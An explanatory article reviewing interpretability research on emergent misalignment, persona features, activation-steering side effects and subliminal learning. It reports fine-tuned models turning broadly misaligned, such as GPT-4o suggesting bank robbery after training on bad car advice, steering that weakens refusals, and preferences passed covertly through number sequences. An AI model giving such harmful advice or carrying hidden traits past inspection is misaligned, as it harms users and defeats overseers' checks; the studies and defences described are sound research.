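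Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned it on bad answers in nine areas, including code, health, law and car maintenance. All nine datasets made it misaligned, but correct answers to the same kinds of questions did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

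The researchers then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and steered the original model with each. The ten that caused the most misalignment included several for sarcasm and one the researchers called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

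The ten features were closer to one another than random features are, though not identical, so closeness could still play a part, with one persona feature strengthening others like it. But Wang and colleagues' explanation of how the process starts does not depend on closeness. They suggest that training strengthens the persona because the persona makes the bad answers easier to predict, which would be a learned inference rather than spillover.

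This fits the classroom result well, because a teacher who supplies flawed code on request is not acting maliciously. Some models also mention other characters in their reasoning. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini referred to a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning rewarded it for insecure code. Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score, with no malicious text to imitate, so Wang and colleagues think this training must draw on something the model already represents.

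Misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it left the model more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such results. In its experiments, a similarly fast recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers, and models became easier to misalign again once the lengths matched.

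*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect, so steering in general does not explain the result. However, the features that fine-tuning had strengthened most were no better at causing misalignment than those it had strengthened less.

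Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the web pages, out of a million, that most activated the harmful features. This strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not reliably become misaligned, and many produced incoherent text instead. A language model also wrote new questions and answers inspired by some of the same pages. Training on these did cause misalignment, in up to 10% of the trained models' answers.

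This is a problem for any account in which strengthening a harmful feature is enough to cause broad misbehaviour. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works by linking the role of assistant to a character the model already knows. Raw web pages are a poor guide to how an assistant should answer, so training on a page about a villain may teach the model more about villains without teaching it to answer as one.

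Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They argue that if the whole model had taken on an evil character, its answers should be bad everywhere, not mainly on questions like those in training. When they instead told models to act evil, distance had no consistent effect, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. These findings rule out a complete change of character, but a model could still have learned to adopt the character only in some contexts.

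### Why doesn't the model learn only the narrow lesson?

A model could, in principle, learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that this narrow solution is harder to learn than giving harmful answers in general. A plausible reason is that the narrow solution requires the model to learn an extra condition, that only its medical answers should be harmful. If all the training questions are medical, this condition doesn't improve the model's predictions, so training does not reinforce it.

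Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate varied over time. They found no strong examples of runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned outside it. This is consistent with the general solution being easier to find, although other training methods might produce the narrower one.

This account is compatible with persona features, since using an existing "villain" feature would be an easy way for a model to give harmful answers. It could also involve a different kind of closeness. Arturi and colleagues reported that misaligned models share parameter subspaces, meaning that training on different harmful tasks changes the weights along some of the same directions. Training a model on one task then partly trains it on the others, whatever the angle between their features.

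*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers a possible reason for the sharing. On artificial tasks, misalignment spread further between subjects when the original model had learned the task well. A model that is good at a task may use the same computation for every subject, so changing that computation for one subject also changes it for the others. The shared computation resembles the neurons in the first section that serve more than one feature.

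Researchers still disagree about how much harmful tasks share. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained to give bad medical advice, one risky financial advice and one dangerous advice about sport. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Training on finance also made bad answers to medical questions more likely, and vice versa.

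All three datasets consist of advice, however. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from several fine-tuned versions of the model Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model that gave bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the model's own direction instead reduced the rate to 1.3%. If every kind of emergent misalignment used the same direction, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

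### Removing harmful features during training

Experiments that interfere with training are better evidence about causes than measurements of angles. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning, which identifies directions that represent unwanted concepts and removes them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The model still learned the training task but gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers, so the harmful directions do seem to help cause the misbehaviour.

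But the spillover and persona explanations both predict this result. Removing the "toxic speech" direction would remove any spillover into it, and would also stop training from strengthening that direction as a way to predict the code.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead. They chose 20 SAE features that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For the features that rise with misalignment, the training loss became

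$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

Here *z* is a feature's activity on a token, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, which is calculated for each token and then averaged over the training text. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes more active than in the original model. The opposite penalty applied to features whose activity falls with misalignment.

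Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after ordinary training on bad financial advice. A strong penalty on 20 features reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also stopped the later layers from changing, they reduced misalignment by a similar amount with little loss of coherence. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from training on six other kinds of bad advice or code. Averaged over these six, one setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by only 4%. Penalising random features had much less effect, or none.

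The model could therefore learn to give bad financial advice without strengthening these features, as we would expect if strengthening them is normally a side effect. The result also fits the idea that the narrow solution exists but is harder to find, since the penalty steers training away from the easier one.

With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the model was now using other features in the same layer or in earlier layers. The model may have found another way to misalignment because misalignment helps with the task. But closeness alone could also explain the return, since 20 features are unlikely to include every harmful neighbour, and spillover into the remaining ones could have built up over time.

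Nadaf got a stronger result by removing a group of directions that distinguish the model's activations for reckless speakers from those for careful ones. To find them, Nadaf had the original Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and compared the activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When the directions were added to the original model, as many as 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

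However, the model apparently failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, so its good behaviour elsewhere is less surprising. Nadaf used the same alignment score to measure both, which makes it hard to tell whether the method stopped the misbehaviour from spreading or just kept the model from learning the bad advice.

Nadaf also tested spillover more directly, by stopping the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona directions, rather than removing those directions from the activations. If misalignment came from updates that pointed partly in those directions, this should have reduced it, but the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This is evidence against the simplest version of spillover, in which each update adds a little of the harmful feature along with the intended one. But the experiment used one model, and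 changes elsewhere in the network could still have activated the persona directions indirectly. Nadaf suspects that similar edits made after training failed because they targeted the wrong directions in the weights.

None of these experiments changed the distance between two features, which is central to Minegishi and colleagues' explanation. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and propose moving features closer together or further apart, then checking for misalignment. If the "insecure code" feature caused less misalignment after researchers moved it away from the "toxic speech" feature, with both otherwise intact, that would be much stronger evidence that closeness is the cause. If the model became just as misaligned, closeness would look more like a sign that the two features are related in meaning.

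## Can the angle between two behaviours predict side effects?

The neighbour idea is hard to test with fine-tuning, because researchers choose the training examples but not the direction in which training pushes the model. With steering, they choose the direction by adding the vector for one behaviour, such as giving concise answers, and can then measure how other behaviours change.

If overlap alone caused side effects, the cosine between two behaviours' directions would predict the sign and size of those effects. Changing behaviour A should also affect behaviour B as much as changing B affects A, because the angle between their directions is the same either way.

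Some examples fit the idea that the angle between two behaviours predicts side effects. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, as the positive correlation between the two traits suggested. The change in carelessness was 18% as large as the change in nervousness. *ORBIT* (2026) gives a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" in one layer of a model, and other researchers have found that making a model more concise makes it seem less expert. But a few pairs can't show whether this holds in general.

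### Steering 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects for 67 behaviours in the models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours included using analogies, making the smallest possible change to faulty code, showing empathy and refusing risky requests.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one version calling for the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The steering direction was the average difference in activations between the two versions. The researchers steered only with directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were derived from, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They still measured the other behaviours, which could change as side effects.

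They then steered each model near its middle layer while it answered 96 prompts. The prompts covered six kinds of task, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can appear as a side effect only on prompts that give it an opportunity. For each prompt they collected four answers at each of five steering strengths, all within the range where the text stayed coherent. This produced about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.

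Finally, they fitted a line through the scores for each pair of behaviours to see how one changed as they steered the other. If the score for giving examples rises from 2.0 at the lowest steering strength to 2.4 at the highest, the side effect is +0.4. The results form a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

The matrix seems fairly reliable. When Ong and colleagues built it twice from separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. A second judge from another developer ranked answers much as the first had. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. In the weakest check, one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the researcher's ratings matched the judge's closely enough to meet the preset standard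 for only four behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, which occurred when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly made it volunteer more suggestions.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ran from terse answers to elaborate ones with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions. Many steering vectors apparently made answers either more elaborate or terser, which changed dozens of scores together. Length alone did not explain the pattern, since it accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the effects. The scoring did not produce it either, because the strongest pattern in unsteered answers accounted for at most 10% of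 the variance.

This pattern makes it harder to tell from the matrix which behaviours are neighbours. If steering towards analogies makes a model's answers more elaborate, and elaborate answers contain more examples, then analogies and examples will increase together whatever the angle between them. However, roughly half of the significant side effects came mostly from other sources.

### How much does the angle explain?

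Ong and colleagues tested whether the cosine between two steering directions could predict the side effects of behaviours they had left out of the calculation. It explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. They also tried several adjusted versions, such as one that corrects for all the directions pointing broadly the same way, but none explained more than 23% in any model. The best version also differed between models, so nobody could have known in advance which to use.

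As a safety check, developers sometimes measure the cosine between a new steering direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests. They treat a value near zero as a sign that steering will not weaken refusals. In all three models, this cosine had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

Part of the problem is that steering towards one behaviour can affect a second differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Most of these opposite-sign pairs passed further tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

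A symmetric measure, such as the cosine, gives the same number when A and B swap places. It must therefore predict that A's effect on B and B's effect on A are both positive or both negative. If one effect is positive and the other negative, the measure will get one of them wrong.

But asymmetry can't be the main reason the cosine does so badly. A symmetric measure has to get only one of the two signs wrong in each of these pairs, so if they make up 26% of the total, a perfect symmetric measure could still get 87% of the signs right. The angles between steering directions must also fail to capture much of what the two effects have in common.

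### Following the push through later layers

Side effects can be asymmetric because a model may write a behaviour along one direction and read it along another, as in the earlier example of two features 60 degrees apart. Suppose the steering directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while later layers read A along (1, −0.3) and B along (0.3, 1). Steering towards A raises A's reading by 1 and B's by 0.3. Steering towards B raises B's reading by 1 but lowers A's by 0.3. The two steering directions are at right angles, and so are the two reading directions, so neither angle predicts these side effects.

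Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this idea. They recorded between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, without steering. From these, they trained a probe for each behaviour, a direction along which the activations a few layers later best predict the judge's score. They also fitted a matrix, *W*, that predicts those later activations from the activations at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast for the effect of behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

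$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Here *v* is the steering direction and *r* is the probe. Swapping *i* and *j* changes both vectors, so the two forecasts can differ, even in sign.

The forecast ranked the side effects of a newly steered behaviour better than the cosine did. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Both are well below the maximum of 0.83 to 0.91 that measurement noise allows. These figures cover only the behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

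The advantage was much smaller for predicting whether a behaviour would rise or fall. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct sign in the 10% of pairs for which it predicted the largest effects.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast through later layers | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Cosine of steering directions | 66% | 75% | 67% |

Both methods did better than always guessing the more common sign, which was right 50% to 58% of the time, but the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also works for behaviours that have no reliable steering direction.

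These results don't contradict the cosine's poor overall score, because the table includes only the pairs with the largest predicted effects. A large cosine is some evidence of a side effect's direction, but a small cosine is weak evidence that there will be no side effect. The forecast has a similar weakness, since the 10% of pairs it flagged included only about a fifth of the largest side effects.

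The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered. The measured behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%. Initiative and giving examples, for instance, seem to change easily whichever behaviour researchers steer. A list of such sensitive behaviours identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but researchers can make this list only after steering a model many times.

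### When a behaviour has more than one direction

The angle between two behaviours may not have a single correct value. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector for formality, politeness and sentiment had a negligible effect on the models' behaviour. If the two vectors have the same length, their sum lies 45 degrees from the original steering vector. Two such sums, made with different random vectors, typically have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, although both steer towards the same behaviour. The vector for a third behaviour could therefore be closer to one sum than to the other.

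Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, therefore represent each behaviour by a plane instead of a single direction. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset contained five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, sexual, deceptive, in breach of copyright, or against a platform's policies. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and recorded the difference in activations. The two directions along which these differences varied most defined the plane for that kind of request.

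To compare two planes, they found the smallest angle between a line in one and a line in the other, then the smallest angle between lines at right angles to the first pair. The overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\cos^2\theta_1 + \cos^2\theta_2}{2}$$

The overlap between two planes is 1 if they coincide and 0 if every line in one is at right angles to every line in the other. A floor and a wall have an overlap of 0.5, because they share the line where they meet but are otherwise perpendicular.

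Any two of these planes might look similar because both contain the general difference between refusing and complying, so Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions most closely related to that difference before measuring the overlap. The average overlap was still 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with less than 0.001 for random planes.

They then tested for side effects by deleting the part of the activations that lay in one plane, a more drastic intervention than ordinary steering, which adds a direction. They measured the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "REFUSE" and "COMPLY". In Llama-3-8B, deleting a plane changed this log ratio by an average of 4.06 for its own kind of request and 3.71 for the other kinds. A change of 4 multiplies or divides the ratio by about 55. Deleting a random plane changed the log ratio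 by only 0.013.

The effects were asymmetric here too. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the plane for deceptive requests had a large effect on sexual and harmful ones, but deleting the planes for those had little effect on deceptive requests. The correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounted for about 18%, 5% and 3% of the variation. These figures are similar to those for the cosine in Ong's study, which used different models and methods.

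Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap helps identify which pairs can interact, while a second angle, which they call decision coupling, is related to how strongly they do. Decision coupling is the angle between the plane they delete and the directions for the decision to refuse or comply. The strongest effects occurred mainly when the two planes overlapped a lot and the deleted plane was close to the decision directions. Decision coupling can also help explain the asymmetry, because one of two overlapping planes may be much closer to those directions than the other.

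There were exceptions, including some strong effects between planes with little overlap. Among the larger models, overlap was associated with stronger effects in Llama-3.3-70B and, more weakly, in Gemma-3-27B, but not in Mistral-Small-24B. One analysis of these models even linked greater distance from the decision to larger side effects.

The decision may also seem important partly because of how the experiment worked. Sharma and colleagues removed the decision directions before measuring overlap, but not before deleting the planes. Deleting a plane close to the decision could therefore delete part of the decision, and since they measured every kind of request by that same decision, we would expect the effects to spread. They found similar patterns for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user says, but again compared different subjects using a single kind of decision.

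### Does it help to pull features apart?

If overlap causes side effects, steering with vectors at right angles to each other should reduce them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that this makes steering several traits at once more reliable but does not eliminate interference. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, apparently because some examples meant to show one trait also showed the other, a problem that changing the vectors cannot fully correct.

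Steering vectors that are nearly at right angles can still have overlapping effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086, yet steering one trait changed others. The paper attributes this to several of the vectors causing the same general change in how independently the model acts.

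In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created a link between two behaviours and then tried to remove the overlap. They trained a language model on 1,000 documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. When they later steered the model towards the duck's style, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of its answers. Steering had no such effect without training on the documents.

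They then subtracted from the style vector the part that pointed along the direction for discouraging friendships. The model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of its answers. For two other fictional characters, the rates after the same subtraction were up to 70% and 80%. These are the highest rates across many layers and steering strengths, on only ten test questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But overlap between the two vectors can't explain the whole effect. The model had learned to associate the two behaviours, and later layers could presumably use one as a cue for the other.

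A more thorough approach is to change the model so that its features overlap less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this with Gemma 2 2B and an SAE of 65,536 features. They first trained the SAE further on mathematics problems, with a penalty for overlap between its feature directions:

$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (f_j\cdot f_k)^2$$

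Here each *f* is a feature's direction and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. They then inserted the SAE halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through its features. They kept the directions fixed and fine-tuned the rest of the model to adapt to them.

They also proved an upper limit on how far a model's output can differ, on average, from what it would be if an intervention changed only its intended feature. In their simplified model, the part of the limit due to strengthening feature *j* by *δ* is proportional to

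$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (f_j\cdot f_k)^2$$

The formula shows why many small overlaps can matter, but it also suggests that a penalty can have only a limited effect. With 65,536 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the sum would average about 28.4. Even the best arrangement could reduce it only to about 27.4, given the minimum stated earlier for average squared overlap. The penalty can therefore help mainly by removing overlaps that are larger than chance, such as those between features with similar meanings, or by leaving the model with fewer features.

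To test the method, Miller and colleagues took 30 word problems about a man or boy and replaced the feature for his name with the feature for another name. They tried every ordered pair of 12 names, which gave 3,960 tests. Without the penalty, the model used the new name 62.2% of the time. With the strongest penalty, it did so 74.9% of the time, and its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In one case, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums. The model's answer was about Aquaman, and it still correctly calculated how many pages he wrote in a year.

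On the more direct measures of interference, only the strongest penalty produced a gain. With that penalty, an answer shared slightly more of its wording with the original answer (77.3% compared with 76.3%), and the set of active features changed slightly less. Two milder penalties gave results that were mixed or worse than those with no penalty. Tests with a smaller Llama model also showed more reliable name swaps under stronger penalties.

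Using the new name more often shows that the intended change worked better, but it doesn't show that the change had fewer side effects. Keeping accuracy stable on sums is also a fairly easy test, because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on who is doing it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing other kinds of task.

The strongest penalty also left the model using about a third fewer SAE features. This alone would lower the smallest possible interference by at least a third, according to the formula for the best arrangement, so some of the benefit may come from storing less. The two stages of extra training took about 24 hours on four large graphics processors. Overlaps between related features can be useful, as they were for "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto's network, but the penalty treats them the same as accidental ones, so it could also have drawbacks outside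 mathematics.

### From steering to training

None of this directly answers the question about fine-tuning. Steering adds the same vector at every word, whatever the text is about, whereas the effects of fine-tuning also depend on how much the training inputs overlap with the inputs where the other behaviour appears. Steering towards one behaviour could therefore change a second behaviour strongly, while training on the first hardly changes the second because the training examples look nothing like the situations in which it appears.

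Unlike steering, fine-tuning can also suppress its own side effects if they make the training examples harder to predict, or strengthen them if they make the examples easier to predict.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that layer depth affected the spread of unsafe behaviour differently in fine-tuning and steering. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, changing only three neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the unsafe behaviour spread to other subjects. Once a model had learned the behaviour well, it spread less after training the last layers than after training the first. They then steered one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, towards unsafe advice. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and its tendency to spread did not consistently rise or fall with depth.

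The steering results were noisy because steering in the early and late layers produced little unsafe advice. The fine-tuning pattern did not hold for sycophancy, which spread about equally whichever layers were trained. Even so, the layer where steering has the strongest effect is evidently a poor guide to where training will have the widest effect.

In Hahm's experiments, however, steering and training led to the same side effects. Fine-tuning the model to explain science like a rubber duck also made it discourage friendships, although the new training examples did not mention friendship. Across three fictional characters and two models, the side effect appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, but in none when the researchers left out the documents about the character. The model had already learned the link from these documents, so either method could bring it out. Steering may be a better guide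 to associations that a model already has than to new ones that training might create.

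## Have truly unrelated features been shown to affect each other?

Most of the links described so far had some basis in meaning or experience. Hahm's models connected a duck's style with discouraging friendships because they were trained on documents that paired them. If insecure code lies close to toxic speech, that is probably because the training text relates them in some way. To show that unrelated features can affect each other, researchers need cases that shared meaning cannot explain. They have found a few, mostly in experiments designed to produce them.

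### Learning the background along with the object

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that, in a simple setting, a neural network learns background features that don't help it tell the classes apart. Grass would be such a feature for a network learning to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels, if both kinds of picture contained the same amount of grass on average.

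Their network has one layer of ReLU neurons with random initial weights. By chance, some neurons start out responding slightly more to cows. Training strengthens this preference until such a neuron fires for nearly every cow and hardly any camels. Whenever the neuron fires for a cow, training adds a little of everything in the picture to its weights, including the grass. When it fires for a camel, training subtracts the same things. The overall push towards grass is proportional to

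$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{cow}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{camel}})\;\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\; z\big]$$

Here *z* is the amount of grass, and each **1** equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 100 pictures of cows and 100 of camels, with an average of 0.5 units of grass per picture. If the neuron fires for all the cows and ten of the camels, the cows add 50 and the camels subtract 5, which leaves 45. Without the ReLU, all 200 pictures would count, and the camels would subtract the same 50 that the cows add. Zhang and colleagues prove that networks without the ReLU do not learn the background.

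The proof shows that a large group of neurons that start with a preference for one class come to prefer it almost totally, and that their weights then grow along both the useful features and the background ones. The error falls close to zero on pictures like those in training. But a large enough change in the background can push a neuron's input below the threshold, so that it stops responding to the cow as well.

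The grass and the cow affect each other because they appear in the same pictures and feed the same neuron. They are unrelated only in the sense that grass doesn't help to identify the animal. In the proof, the background and useful features lie at right angles and the network has plenty of neurons, so neither a small angle between the features nor a shortage of space is the cause. Adding more neurons would not necessarily help, as is also true of features that share a neuron by chance.

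The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, an image model that performs well on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The copies did about as well as CLIP on familiar pictures, but on unfamiliar ones based on the ImageNet collection, they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Feature contamination could explain this shortfall, but other explanations are possible.

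In a more specific test, the researchers added red pixels around photographs, regardless of their content. The features the network learned were visibly different in colour from those it learned without the red pixels. These networks all started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pretraining on varied data reduces the problem, but they have only preliminary evidence.

### A preference hidden in numbers

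In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained no mention of animals (summarised in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*).

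Preferences unrelated to animals can also pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions did so in seven of eight models. The increase ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud's explanation, which assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights. In a model with only two weights, the liking for owls might be the first weight plus twice the second, and the number the model writes might be the first weight plus half the second. One step of training on owls would raise the teacher's weights by 1 and 2, in proportion to how much each matters for owls, so the teacher's number would rise by 2.

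To copy that rise, the student changes its own weights in proportion to how much each one affects the number. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go up by 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's liking for owls goes up by 0.4.

This works even if liking owls makes the number smaller. Suppose the number is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's number now falls by 1. Copying it changes the student's weights by −0.1 and +0.1, so the student's liking for owls still rises by 0.1.

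In general, let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights and *J* a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student's first step is *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta \cdot \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so copying the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, at least for one small step.

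The argument fails if the two models differ. Suppose the teacher's number is its first weight plus half its second, but the student's number is its first weight minus its second. The teacher's number rises by 2. Training the student to copy this rise changes its weights by +0.2 and −0.2, so its preference for owls falls by 0.2.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts beyond one step. They added three meaningless outputs to a small network that reads handwritten digits. After training a teacher on the digits, they trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, using only images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

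At each training step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. The cosine between them averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps, so the small effects added up. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still learned to match the extra outputs. This is strong evidence that the removed part caused the gain in accuracy. Random noise has nothing to do with digits, so the link must come from the weights that both sets of outputs share.

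### Why would numbers carry a liking for owls?

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an explanation based on crowding. A language model has far more tokens than its final layer has dimensions, so the directions for some unrelated tokens must overlap. If "owl" overlaps with "087", a teacher model that favours owls will output "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learns to output "087" will become more likely to output "owl". Zur and colleagues call such pairs entangled tokens.

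In a test that involved no training, telling the model Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. The numbers entangled with an animal also tended to be more common in lists written by teacher models that liked that animal.

But when Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing tokens with a probability below 5%, which should exclude most entangled numbers, the success rate for owls was still about 28%, down from 60%. They concluded that these tokens contribute to the effect but do not fully explain it.

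Schrodi and colleagues later provided stronger evidence that entangled tokens are not required. Blank and colleagues report that students in that study still acquired the preference when trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it. Schrodi's group traced most of the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect.

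*Was it owl a dream*, an informal write-up of one night's research, raises another doubt. In a small Llama model, a prompt to like a particular animal raised or lowered the scores of all number tokens by similar amounts. The most "entangled" numbers might therefore just be the highest values in a noisy distribution. The author considers the evidence inconclusive. One suggestion in the discussion is that "087" is "OWL" spelled in digits that look like letters. If so, the two items in the best-known entangled pair would be related.

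Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on particular tokens. Telling a model to love owls has much the same effect as steering it with a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model trained on those numbers learns a similar direction because that helps it predict them, and the direction makes the student love owls too.

To test this, they removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers gained almost none of the preference. When they undid the change along the learned direction in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. Students could also learn random directions with no recognisable meaning. So the numbers apparently contain traces of many directions, whether or not these relate to numbers.

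### Are the links really accidental?

The traces could still have some meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They reason that random noise in the weights should weaken meaningful links like this by drowning out what the model has learned, but strengthen accidental links by adding more of them.

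Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to the teacher and the student, as much as they could while the models still followed instructions. The increase in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This supports the accidental explanation, though the noise might also have made the models easier to change by any kind of training. Hadley and Gultepe say the result does not prove that noise is the only cause.

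Tang and colleagues tested how much the effect depends on the teacher and student being the same model. They used small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

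| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

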